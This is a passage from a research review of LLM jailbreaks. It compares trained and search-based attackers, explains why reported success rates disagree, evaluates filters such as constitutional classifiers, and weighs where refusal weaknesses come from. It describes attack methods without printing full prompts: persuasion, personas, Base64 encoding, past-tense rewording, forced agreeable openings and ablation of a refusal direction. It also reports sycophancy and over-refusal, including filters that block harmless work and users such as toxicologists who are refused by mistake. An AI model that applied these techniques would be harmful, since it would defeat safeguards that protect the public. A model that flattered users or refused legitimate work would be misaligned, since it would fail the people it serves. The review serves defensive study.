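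$$100{,}000 + 2N < 20N \;\Rightarrow\; N > \frac{100{,}000}{18} \approx 5{,}560.$$

For AdvBench's 520 requests, search would need 10,400 queries and the learned attacker 101,040. Someone with a single request has no reason to train an attacker, but could use one that is already trained. A company that tests every new version of its model might quickly pass 5,560 requests, roughly the point beyond which the learned attacker needs fewer total queries than search.

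In published figures, the number of requests needed before training an attacker model saves time varies widely with the method it replaces. AdvPrompter took about 16 hours to train against a model with 7 billion parameters, then wrote each prompt in one or two seconds. Character-level and word-level searches took a little over 20 minutes per request. On comparable hardware, training AdvPrompter would save time over these searches after about 45 requests.

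The saving over PAIR is much smaller. Jailbreak-R1 needed 2.05 attempts per successful request and PAIR needed 2.34, with a limit of five. If that limit also applied to the reported success rates, including attempts spent on failed requests raises the figures to about 4.7 and 9.2 attempts per success. A training run of 100,000 queries would then need about 22,000 successes to save as many queries as it used. A run that large is plausible, because PsychJail's imitation stage alone used more than 28,000 messages.

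A search-based attack can adapt immediately when a developer changes the target model, whereas a learned attacker may need retraining. Paulus and colleagues showed this when they used AdvPrompter for defence. They generated 2,000 attack prompts, paired them with refusals and fine-tuned the target models on them. On requests outside the training set, the attack success rate within six tries fell from 82% to 4% on Vicuna and from 93% to 2% on Mistral, while scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

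Retraining the attacker on the improved targets restored part of its success, but it was only about a third as effective as before. So the fine-tuning had done more than block the kinds of prompts one attacker had learned to write, though it hadn't removed the weakness.

A learned attacker is fast enough to make it practical for defenders to produce thousands of such training examples. Variety matters just as much, because a model trained to refuse 2,000 versions of one trick may still be jailbroken by another. Guo and colleagues reported a diversity score of 0.96 to 0.99 for their attacker, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for PAIR. A high score was to be expected, though, because training had rewarded nearly the same measure.

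A learned attacker that sends only one message also can't revise it after a refusal, which Guo and colleagues list as a limitation. PsychJail can revise its message after a refusal, and in that respect it resembles a search limited to five queries.

### Trained attackers that also search

Several systems combine the two approaches. Paulus and colleagues used their trained attacker to suggest which words to try in a word-by-word search (the other method called AutoDAN). The combination succeeded about as often as the original search, or more often, and ran roughly ten times faster.

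A program can also learn which attacks to try and leave the writing to an ordinary language model. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), researchers at Capital One start with about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics collected from public sources. Pairing each request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possible combinations. According to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, a very small network learns from each result which combinations are likely to work and passes them to an attacker model, which writes the prompt. The network can favour either variety or repeated success.

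Over 10,000 trials, the system succeeded more than twice as often as random combinations on three open models. What it learned on one model also worked on another without retraining. Each run took 70 to 120 hours of computing on graphics processors. The system found a working prompt for nearly every request in a standard benchmark, but it had 10,000 practice trials and up to 150 attempts at each request.

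Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) studied a similar hybrid in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*. Their trained network chooses one of five kinds of edit, such as shortening or rephrasing, and a helper model applies it to a jailbreak template. They point out that earlier work on this design had no control group, so they also sent the plain requests. The table shows the better of two reward designs for each target.

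| Target model | Plain request | Trained search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.3% | 63.1% |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8% | 59.2% |

The gains range from 10 to 47 points on models much smaller than the leading ones. A reply counted as a success if it resembled a reference answer and contained no refusal words. Some reference answers may be refusals, which Mohammedalamen and colleagues admit could inflate the success rates.

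The paper names frequent, graded rewards as a main reason for the method's success, but the evidence is mixed. Graded rewards worked better on the two Llama models, while a simple reward for success or failure worked better on the other two models. Increasing the number of possible edits from five to ten made the attacker worse on every target, probably because it had too few trials to learn which edits were useful.

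## Why reported success rates differ, and what deployed safeguards change

In 2024, Zeng and colleagues got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 to 94% of their requests by rewriting them persuasively. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, ran the same attack on Claude Sonnet 4 and got answers to 3%. Headline figures for other conversational attacks are just as scattered:

| Study | Year | Attack | Target | Attempts per request | Judge | Plain request | Attack |
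|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff and colleagues | 2026 | Reasoning models as attackers | Nine models together | 36 conversations of ten turns | Three models, top score only | At most 4% per target | 97% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 2024 | Persuasive rewriting | GPT-3.5 | Up to 400 | GPT-4, top score only | 0%, on other requests | 94% |
| *PsychJail* | 2026 | Trained persuader | Four small open models | Up to 5 turns | HarmBench classifier | Not measured | 87% |
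| Jordan | 2026 | Retreat after a larger request | Opus 5 | 1 | Two models that must agree | 29% | 66% |
| Meincke and colleagues | 2026 | Seven principles of influence | Three small commercial models | 1 | A model, partial help counts | 35%, matched control | 51% |
| Shah and colleagues | 2023 | Persona | GPT-4 | 1 | GPT-4 | 0.2% | 42% |
| Luo and Han | 2026 | Persuasive rewriting | GPT-4o | Up to 80 | HarmBench classifier | 11% | 41% |
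| Luo and Han | 2026 | Persuasive rewriting | Claude Sonnet 4 | Up to 80 | HarmBench classifier | 9% | 3% |
| Luo and Han | 2026 | "Do Anything Now" persona | GPT-4o | Up to 5 | HarmBench classifier | 7% | 0% |

No two of these studies share a target, a limit on attempts and a judge, so the last column can't serve as a ranking.

### How much of a success rate is persistence

Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of working each time someone tries it. After 10 and 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

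$$1-0.95^{10} \approx 40\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

A researcher who counts single replies would report a 5% success rate for this attack, while one who allows 50 tries would report 92%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

The 92% is too high for most real attacks, though, because it assumes that every request has the same 5% chance. If request $i$ has its own chance $p_i$ of success on each try, the rate after $N$ tries on $n$ requests is

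$$\mathrm{ASR}_N = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^N.$$

Three hypothetical sets of requests, all with the same success rate on a single try, show how much the spread of these chances matters.

| Chances within the set | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request works 5% of the time | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| Half work 10% of the time, half never | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| One in twenty always works, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

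Real requests can come close to the bottom row. Luo and Han sent 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o without any attack. It answered 7 of them within 5 tries, 7 within 15, 8 within 36 and 11 within 80. GPT-4o went on refusing nearly all the requests it had refused five times. If every request had had the same independent chance of being answered on each try, the share answered would have grown from 7% after five tries to 69% after 80.

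The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on what repeating one unchanged prompt can achieve. An attack that changes its prompt can do better, because each new version may succeed on requests where the last one failed. Persuasive rewriting got GPT-4o to answer 41 of the same 100 requests within 80 queries, which is more than repetition alone can explain.

Model settings also contribute to the differences in reported success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled many replies to each of 100 requests at different temperatures (temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word). The average success rate for a single reply stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual requests spread out much more. Near temperature zero, a model gives almost the same reply every time, so repeating a request is pointless. At higher temperatures, more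 requests work some of the time, so repetition helps. Two configurations of a model can therefore have the same success rate for a single reply but very different rates after 50 tries.

Researchers also differ in how they count success when a request has many replies. Some use a separate scoring model to choose the most promising reply, and the judge evaluates only that one. Others have the judge evaluate every reply and count the request as a success if any of them passes. The second method never gives a lower rate, because it also counts successes that the scoring model didn't choose and any failures that the judge passes by mistake.

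### Judges that count empty answers

A reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless to the person asking. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) began by trying to reproduce a published claim that GPT-4 complied with 43% of harmful requests translated into Scots Gaelic. The example published with that claim looked like the start of bomb-making instructions, but the full replies in the reproduction were generally vacuous or incoherent.

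They then measured how far automatic judges overrate such replies. Five people rated 1,361 replies that the team had collected by running 17 jailbreaks on four models with 60 forbidden questions. The team treated the median rating, from 0 (not jailbroken) to 1 (fully jailbroken), as the correct score. In the table, a positive error means that the judge scores replies too highly on average. The last column shows how closely the judge's ranking of the 17 jailbreaks matches the people's ranking, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

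| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching for refusals | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness on a scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| Scoring prompt from PAIR | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT fine-tuned model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Keyword matching overrates replies by almost half the scale. An even bigger problem is that it ranks attacks partly in the opposite order from human raters, so a researcher who picks the best attack by counting non-refusals could easily choose one of the least useful.

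The overcount would be smaller for attacks that work, because a lenient judge would have fewer failed replies to overrate. Few of the 17 jailbreaks had any effect on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, so the team added Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained it to drop its safety training. Even so, the published errors imply that people gave the lowest rating to roughly three quarters of the replies or more.

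The StrongREJECT judges' good results are unsurprising, because the same team chose the standard of usefulness that all the judges were measured against. The HarmBench judge came from another team and did nearly as well, which makes its results in *PsychJail* and in the study by Luo and Han more credible. However, its average error is small partly because its overcounts and undercounts cancel out, and Hong and colleagues found that its verdicts can change a great deal depending on which version of the request it receives.

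Souly and colleagues explain the inflated success rates by noting that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make it less capable. In two experiments designed to isolate this effect, rewriting prompts with jailbreaks significantly reduced the model's ability to answer them. A jailbreak that makes the model worse at programming is of little use to someone who wants help breaking into a website.

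Attacks in ordinary prose probably reduce the quality of the model's answers less than attacks that scramble or translate a request, because the model can still work in a language it knows well. The results from Nguyen and colleagues fit this explanation. Under the StrongREJECT rubric, nearly all of the apparent successes from translation failed, but few of those from persuasive paraphrases did. Nested fiction had more of its apparent successes fail than persuasion did, perhaps because the model spends part of its reply on the plot.

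### Which requests, and what the model would have answered anyway

A high success rate means little if the requests were easy or repetitive. Of the 520 requests in AdvBench, Souly and colleagues count 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions, so a jailbreak that works for bombs counts as 24 successes. Other collections contain questions that nobody could answer from the prompt, such as whether the user's unstated symptoms mean cancer. Some contain questions that aren't forbidden, such as how to use cannabis edibles, which GPT-4 readily answers.

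The StrongREJECT collection has 313 questions in six categories. The team kept only those that the main developers' latest models refused and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. The second condition makes replies easy to check and avoids publishing anything dangerous. It also means that a successful jailbreak on this benchmark doesn't show that a model will reveal hard-to-find knowledge.

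Other researchers, including Meincke and colleagues and Hong and colleagues, deliberately chose some requests that models often answer even without an attack. This raises both the baseline and the attack's success rate.

Luo and Han gave the plain request as many tries as the attack, a comparison that most earlier studies lack. Each percentage below is based on 100 requests.

| Target | Plain request, 5 tries | "Do Anything Now", 5 tries | Plain request, 80 tries | Persuasion, 80 tries |
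|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 95% | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 8% | 9% | 42% |
| Llama 3 | 16% | 57% | 27% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 33% | 67% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 0% | 11% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 1% | 9% | 3% |

Persuasion clearly helped on Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o. On Vicuna it did much worse than asking again, possibly because the rewriting softened some requests, so that Vicuna's answers no longer gave what the original had asked for. On GPT-3.5, persuasion succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 67% for asking again. On Claude Sonnet 4, the difference is six requests, which could be chance.

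The persona prompt raised attack success rates on older open models and lowered them on the three commercial ones. Two other personas, one of them also popular at the time, also had no success against GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han dropped the whole group from their later tests and think developers have trained newer models to resist these fixed characters. These results cover only a few famous prompts, so a newly written character might still do better.

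### Older and newer targets

Some attacks that became known for working on GPT-4 no longer work on its successors. Fang and colleagues ran the same test on ten models, and neither DeepInception, which uses nested stories, nor TAP, which uses a branching search, succeeded on any of the requests to GPT-5.1. Copies of the same attacks had reached success rates of 42% on GPT-4 and 86% on GPT-4o.

A model's age alone is a poor predictor of how well it resists jailbreaks. Llama 2, from 2023, answered fewer plain harmful requests than Llama 3 and resisted persuasion better. A newer attack, which interleaves a harmful task with a harmless one, succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1. Across all 30 attacks, the average success rate was 29.5% against GPT-5.1 and 9.1% against the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

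An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the highest success rate against a model is often more informative than the average. GPT-OSS-120B resisted half the attacks completely, but a prompt that presented the request as material from a crime report succeeded 51% of the time. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern on GPT-5.2, where 16 attacks had an average success rate of 4.7% but one of them, GPTFuzzer, reached 41.8%.

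Success rates also depend on how well the attack's search method suits the target. On GPT-4, attacks that revised their prompts after reading the replies averaged 71.5% in the common test, compared with 45.0% for attacks that drew random variants. On GPT-5.1, the attacks that used replies averaged 26.8%, and those that drew random variants averaged 50.9%. Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps only if the target's refusals contain useful information. The two groups contain different attacks with different carriers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method.

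In pilot runs by Luo and Han, attacks on state-of-the-art commercial models almost never succeeded. They therefore chose weaker targets, because a defence can't show much improvement if attacks already fail without it. That makes sense for testing defences, but it means many published averages describe models below the current frontier. The multi-turn search by Chen and colleagues usually succeeded against newer models, so the near-zero rates for published single-message attacks don't extend to every attack.

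### What happens when someone rebuilds the attacks

Such large disagreements could mean that many papers exaggerate their results. The 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt offer a way to check. The team had the official code for 22 of them and ran each rebuilt version in the original paper's setting, with the same kind of target and requests and, where feasible, the same judge.

The copies' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. The average gap in either direction was 5.7 points, and individual copies ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above.

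The average is slightly inflated because another program tried to find and fix the cause when a copy fell more than ten points short, but did not inspect copies that did unexpectedly well. The repairs raised the average gap of six attacks from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without them, the average for all 30 would have been about −1.5 points, which is still close agreement.

Most of these papers accurately reported what their method produces in the setting they chose. But reproducing a result in the same setting doesn't show whether that setting was a good one. For example, a judge that overrates empty answers will also overrate them in the reproduction.

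The 11 attacks that use a role, story or other context had an average success rate of 81.2% in their papers, and the copies averaged 81.3%. In the common test, which used AdvBench requests, ten targets and GPT-4o as the only judge, contextual attacks averaged 60.1%, about 21 points lower, although the attacks had barely changed. Attacks that package the request as code or another formal structure averaged 66.0%, and those that only reword it averaged 39.3%. The persuasion attack of Zeng and colleagues wasn't among the 30 attacks, so this test has no corresponding figure for persuasion.

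Details missing from the papers also affect measured success rates. The team rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the official code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% from the papers alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the papers. The code mostly supplied small details such as default settings, retries and exact prompt layout. A rival team working only from the paper could easily publish a baseline about 20 points too low without being dishonest.

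### Filters around the model

Many of these experiments leave out the filters that screen user messages and model replies in commercial products. Unlike activation capping, these filters can protect a model without modifying it.

An output filter is particularly useful against social pretexts because it can check the model's answer without assessing whether the user's story is true. A user may persuade the model that she is a nurse or a novelist, but dangerous instructions look much the same whoever asks for them. The filter can still miss an answer that the story disguises, or one whose parts look harmless separately.

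A crude filter can block ordinary work as well as harmful replies. Hong and colleagues tested one that looks for forbidden phrases in replies. It cut six commercial models' average rate of harmful replies from 26.5% to 2.7%. But their accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions fell from about 89% to 29%, and their refusal rate on harmless open-ended tasks rose by almost 30 percentage points.

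A more selective method, which estimates the intent and risk of each message, balanced safety and usefulness much better on five open models. It cut harmful replies from 37.9% to 6.9% and lowered multiple-choice accuracy by only 4 points. Performance fell by about 12 points on instructions with several conditions to satisfy, so a multiple-choice test can miss much of the damage.

Some defences may backfire, but whether a defence appears to work can depend on the choice of judge. One method in the same study, which adds an optimised safety text to the user's prompt, increased harmful replies by 3.2 points under the main judge but reduced them under HarmBench by an amount too small to distinguish from chance.

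Luo and Han combined several filters because one may catch what another misses. They tested their three recommended combinations on two recent small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 harmful requests. The combinations removed 85% to 100% of the successes of five attacks. To measure false alarms, they used 250 harmless prompts close to the boundary of what models refuse. Without filters, neither model rejected any of these prompts. Each model rejected 3 (1.2%) with the lightest combination and 18 to 20 (7.2% to 8.0%) with the two heavier ones.

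These results only partly cover conversational attacks. The team chose the five attacks for their strength on unprotected models, which excluded the personas and the persuasion attack, although one of the five rewrites requests and places them in a scenario. All five send single messages, so the test provides little evidence about conversations that escalate over many turns. The team also selected the attacks before adding the filters, so a method designed to get past those filters might do better.

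### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on filters for a deployed assistant. These filters, called constitutional classifiers, are models that check inputs or outputs against a constitution, a written set of rules about what is allowed. The rules can restrict a narrow subject, such as dangerous chemistry, while permitting ordinary questions close to it.

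*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first paper on the method, reports that the filters resisted a varied set of jailbreaks that the team had kept out of training, including some designed to beat classifiers. Running the filters added 23.7% to the computation needed to produce an answer. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points.

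*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage version that needs less computation. The first stage checks all traffic, and the second examines only what looks suspicious, so the more thorough check seldom runs. The second stage is a fine-tuned copy of Claude Haiku 4.5. The whole system adds 3.5% to the computation required and refuses 0.05% of real queries.

The 0.38 figure is an increase in refusals per conversation, while the 0.05 figure is a refusal rate per query, so their ratio doesn't show that the new system makes seven to eight times fewer mistakes. If each conversation contained five queries and the new system had a 0.05% chance of refusing each one independently, it would interrupt about 0.25% of conversations. It would still look better, but by much less. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so neither figure measures only mistakes.

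The security results use different measures from the attack success rate. People who attacked the new system found 0.00505 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, or about one per 198,000. This measure accounts for effort, so it avoids the problem of comparing one attempt with 400. However, it counts vulnerabilities found rather than harmful answers given, and once someone shares a vulnerability, other people could use it many times before the developer fixes it.

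The attackers also failed to find a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single attack that gets answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. This is a strict standard for the attacker. A method that fully answered seven questions would not count, and one with an independent 90% chance on each question would answer all eight only 43% of the time. A universal jailbreak is still a reasonable concern, because building a weapon takes many steps and an attacker who needs a new trick for each one will take much longer. The result is evidence that such an attack is hard to find, but some individual questions may still have been answered.

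### Who gets refused by mistake

An assistant that gets a million queries a day would refuse 500 of them even at a refusal rate of 0.05%. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of the million came from people who wanted dangerous help, and that the classifier caught all 20. The other 480 refusals, 96% of the total, would fall on people with harmless questions. Most refusals will fall on such people whenever attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

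These mistakes affect some users more than others. The classifier will probably never flag someone asking for a recipe, but it may regularly flag a chemistry teacher or a toxicologist. The difference between 0.05% of Claude's ordinary traffic and up to 8% in Luo and Han's test comes partly from the filters and partly from the prompts, since Luo and Han used only borderline cases. People whose work consists of such cases would want to know the rate on borderline prompts for the system they use.

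A provider can also respond to a user's behaviour over time. Luo and Han note that Anthropic may apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break its rules. An attacker's fiftieth attempt may then face a stronger defence than the first, so a success rate after 50 tries in a laboratory could overstate what an attacker can achieve with one account. However, attackers can open new accounts, and a researcher or novelist whose work sets off false alarms could also face the stricter filters.

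A classifier can avoid interrupting most users only because it covers few subjects. One trained to detect dangerous chemistry is not designed to block the plan for discouraging voters that Transformer obtained from Claude Opus 4.6, or the essays disputing established facts that Nogueira and colleagues collected. The main safeguard against such requests is still the model's own refusal.

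## Whether the weakness comes from pre-training or from later training

When a filter doesn't cover a subject, protection depends on the model's own refusals. To strengthen those refusals, a developer needs to know why a job title or a sad story weakens them. The inheritance account is that the weakness comes from pre-training, in which the model learned from human text how people respond to such cues. A second account is that it comes from post-training, in which human raters may have rewarded the model for agreeing with users. A third is that social cues have no special power, and that refusal training covers a limited range of requests, so any wording outside that range may get through.

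### What each account predicts

If models inherit the weakness from human text during pre-training, base models (models that have only been pre-trained) should already respond to the social cues. Assistants from every developer should respond too, since they all learn from much the same text. If the weakness comes from a habit that raters rewarded, it should be slight or absent in base models and vary by developer, because companies collect their own ratings. If it comes from a gap in refusal training, unfamiliar wording with no social content should work as well as a social pretext.

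The comparison between developers is the weakest of these tests. Companies use similar post-training methods, so a habit that all their models share could come from either stage. A habit learned in pre-training could also vary between companies' models if one company's refusal examples cover it and another's don't.

Some algebra helps to separate the stages. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. Let $o$ be the odds that the model complies with a prompt, and let $g$ be the extra reward for complying instead of refusing, which is negative for harmful requests. If training reaches its ideal result, then

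$$o_{\text{after}} = o_{\text{before}}\, e^{g/\beta}.$$

Dividing this equation for a prompt with a social cue by the same equation for its matched control gives the odds ratio (OR) between them:

$$\ln \mathrm{OR}_{\text{after}} = \ln \mathrm{OR}_{\text{before}} + \frac{g_{\text{cue}} - g_{\text{control}}}{\beta}.$$

The first term on the right is the effect the cue already had, and the second is what the training adds. The second term is zero unless the training treats the two prompts differently. In the invented example of the stranger and the relative, the odds ratio stayed at 5.4 because the second term was zero. When the relative's odds fell fivefold instead of twentyfold, the second term was $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, and the odds ratio rose to 22.

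Real training does not reach the ideal. The starting model has also usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the first term can include the effects of some early post-training.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. A model learns to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set the first two aims against the third. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

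The team tried 30 methods on 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests and labelled the replies by hand. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, whatever its quality.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Harmful request among unrelated ones | 44% | 47% |
| Request and reply in Base64, a text encoding | 34% | 38% |
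| Rules against typical refusal phrases | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction to open with agreement | 22% | 0% |
| Instruction to open with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |

The last four rows test competing objectives. On GPT-4, an agreeable opening worked on seven requests and a neutral greeting on two. Wei and colleagues explain that refusals rarely follow an agreeable opening in pre-training text, so a model that has begun that way tends to continue rather than refuse. Their explanation therefore relies partly on pre-training, even though the objectives conflict only once a developer adds safety training.

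The Base64 result is a better example of a gap in refusal training, since an encoded request contains no visible social cue. GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't decode Base64, and the attack succeeded on only 3% of requests. GPT-4 could decode it but hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests written in it.

Claude 1.3 resisted every role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tested but was still vulnerable to encoding and to mixed requests. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It even refused a harmless question placed inside the role-play prompts, so the training seems to have taught it to reject the format. Later training can evidently suppress whatever pre-training contributes to the power of role-play, though perhaps crudely.

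Wei and colleagues describe their confirmation as "indirect" because the companies don't publish their models or training data, and so call for open replications. Later papers have applied their scheme to social pretexts. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) both list claims of an educational or research purpose under competing objectives. The 2025 paper adds that the specific reasons for such failures remain poorly understood.

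### A change of tense

Encoded text is an extreme case of unfamiliar wording. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested a much smaller change. They had GPT-3.5 rephrase 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to 20 times each, and had GPT-4 judge the replies. They also ran the test with the future tense.

| Target model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
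|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

Repeated attempts explain only part of this, because a single past-tense version succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. The measured rates also depend on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the success rates within 20 tries were 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude.

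These results show that a prompt needs no flattery, authority or fictional character to weaken a refusal. Unfamiliar wording alone may not be enough, since the future tense worked less well on every model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal training may include more requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models may treat questions about history as more benign. The first explanation is a gap in refusal training, while the second could be a habit learned from human text, in which people discuss past crimes openly.

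Rephrasing a request as a question about the past may also make it milder. When the attack succeeded on OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before answering, the replies were often less specific, and some didn't provide what the original request had asked for. The concern about softened requests in the persuasion studies therefore applies here too.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a mix of ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense questions paired with refusals, and tested it on requests outside the training set. When refusals made up 5% of the mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. When refusals made up 2%, the attack still worked 24% of the time, but the model refused only 6% of the harmless requests.

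Adding the missing examples to refusal training fixed this weakness, as we would expect if a gap in that training had caused it. But enough training could also override a habit learned in pre-training, so we can't tell from the fix which stage caused the weakness.

Other changes of format can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse less when they must answer a multiple-choice question with a letter. But in the common test of 30 rebuilt attacks, attacks that only reworded the request did clearly worse than those that used a role, story or other context. That difference is harder to explain by unfamiliarity alone, although the two groups also used different search methods.

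Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, tried to separate social and non-social features statistically. They combined 100 prompt templates with 50 harmful requests, sent the resulting prompts to seven models, and labelled 37 features of the prompts. They identified a positive character description and the number of steps in the task as direct causes of harmful answers.

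The dataset has 35,000 attempts but only 100 templates, and most of the features belong to the template, so the dataset is smaller for this purpose than it looks. The effects of features that often occur together would be hard to tell apart. The team's follow-up is more convincing, because adding the features they had identified raised success rates. A social feature and a non-social one both seem to matter, and none of the three accounts alone fits that result.

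### What human raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of another social habit, sycophancy. A sycophantic model tends to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user's mistake. All five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, behaved this way. When users challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

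To see what human feedback rewards, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's training data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They used those features to predict which reply people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but its effect was small, since no single feature changed the chance of a reply being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful replies.

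*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the same Anthropic dataset and two others, distinguishing warranted agreement from agreement with claims the model should have corrected.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
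| Chatbot Arena, votes from users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. On invalid moral claims, raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but slightly favoured the less agreeable one in Community Alignment. So developers who use different data could reward different habits, as the post-training account predicts. But the data don't support the claim that raters generally prefer flattery.

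A strong preference for agreement among raters would not by itself explain why a social cue works. If raters reward agreement equally no matter who is asking, the model becomes more compliant with everyone. The reward raises $g_{\text{cue}}$ and $g_{\text{control}}$ by the same amount and cancels out of the odds ratio. For this preference to make the model comply more with a sister than with a stranger, raters would have to reward compliance more when a sister asks.

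Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters favoured validating replies more strongly when the user showed little openness to disagreement. They also found a social effect outside training: across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. These results concern agreement with claims, and a model that agrees too readily may still refuse harmful requests.

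Sharma and colleagues also measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Some forms increased, but sycophancy was already present at the start. They infer that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too, though their data can't show how much each of those two stages contributed.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Some researchers study a model's internal activity to find where refusal breaks down. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a "refusal direction" by subtracting a chat model's average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. The model answered many of 100 harmful requests it would normally refuse when they removed this direction throughout the model, and it refused harmless requests when they added it.

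*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) later found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. *Minionese* (2026) summarises other work that found families of directions that can control refusal.

A model that refuses through such a narrow mechanism could be vulnerable to many kinds of prompts, social or not, if they weaken the same signal. This favours the third account as a description of how refusals fail, but it doesn't explain why a particular cue weakens the signal.

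In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues found that the signal for harmfulness was clearest at the last word of the user's message, while the signal for refusal appeared mainly at the formatting markers between that message and the assistant's reply. When they removed those markers, refusal of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% on Llama 2, from 96% to 59% on Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% on Qwen2 7B.

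Removing a few markers of the conversation format weakens refusal on all three models, even though it adds no social pressure. Developers teach models this format in post-training, so the result suggests that part of the refusal habit is tied to it.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness and refusal signals do different things by asking the models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness signal tended to change the answer to yes, while strengthening the refusal signal tended to produce a no, which is how refusals usually begin. They also found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal judgement of harm. That judgement may come from pre-training, but the study covers only chat models. Zhao and colleagues suggest tracking the harmfulness signal through the stages of training, which would test this directly.

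Some persuasive prompts led the model to represent harmful requests internally as harmless, but this may not show that persuasion works on the model's understanding of a request, where knowledge from pre-training matters most. The prompts came from the paraphrasing method of Zeng and colleagues, which sometimes made requests milder. In those cases, a weaker harm signal would be accurate.

### Which jailbreaks transfer

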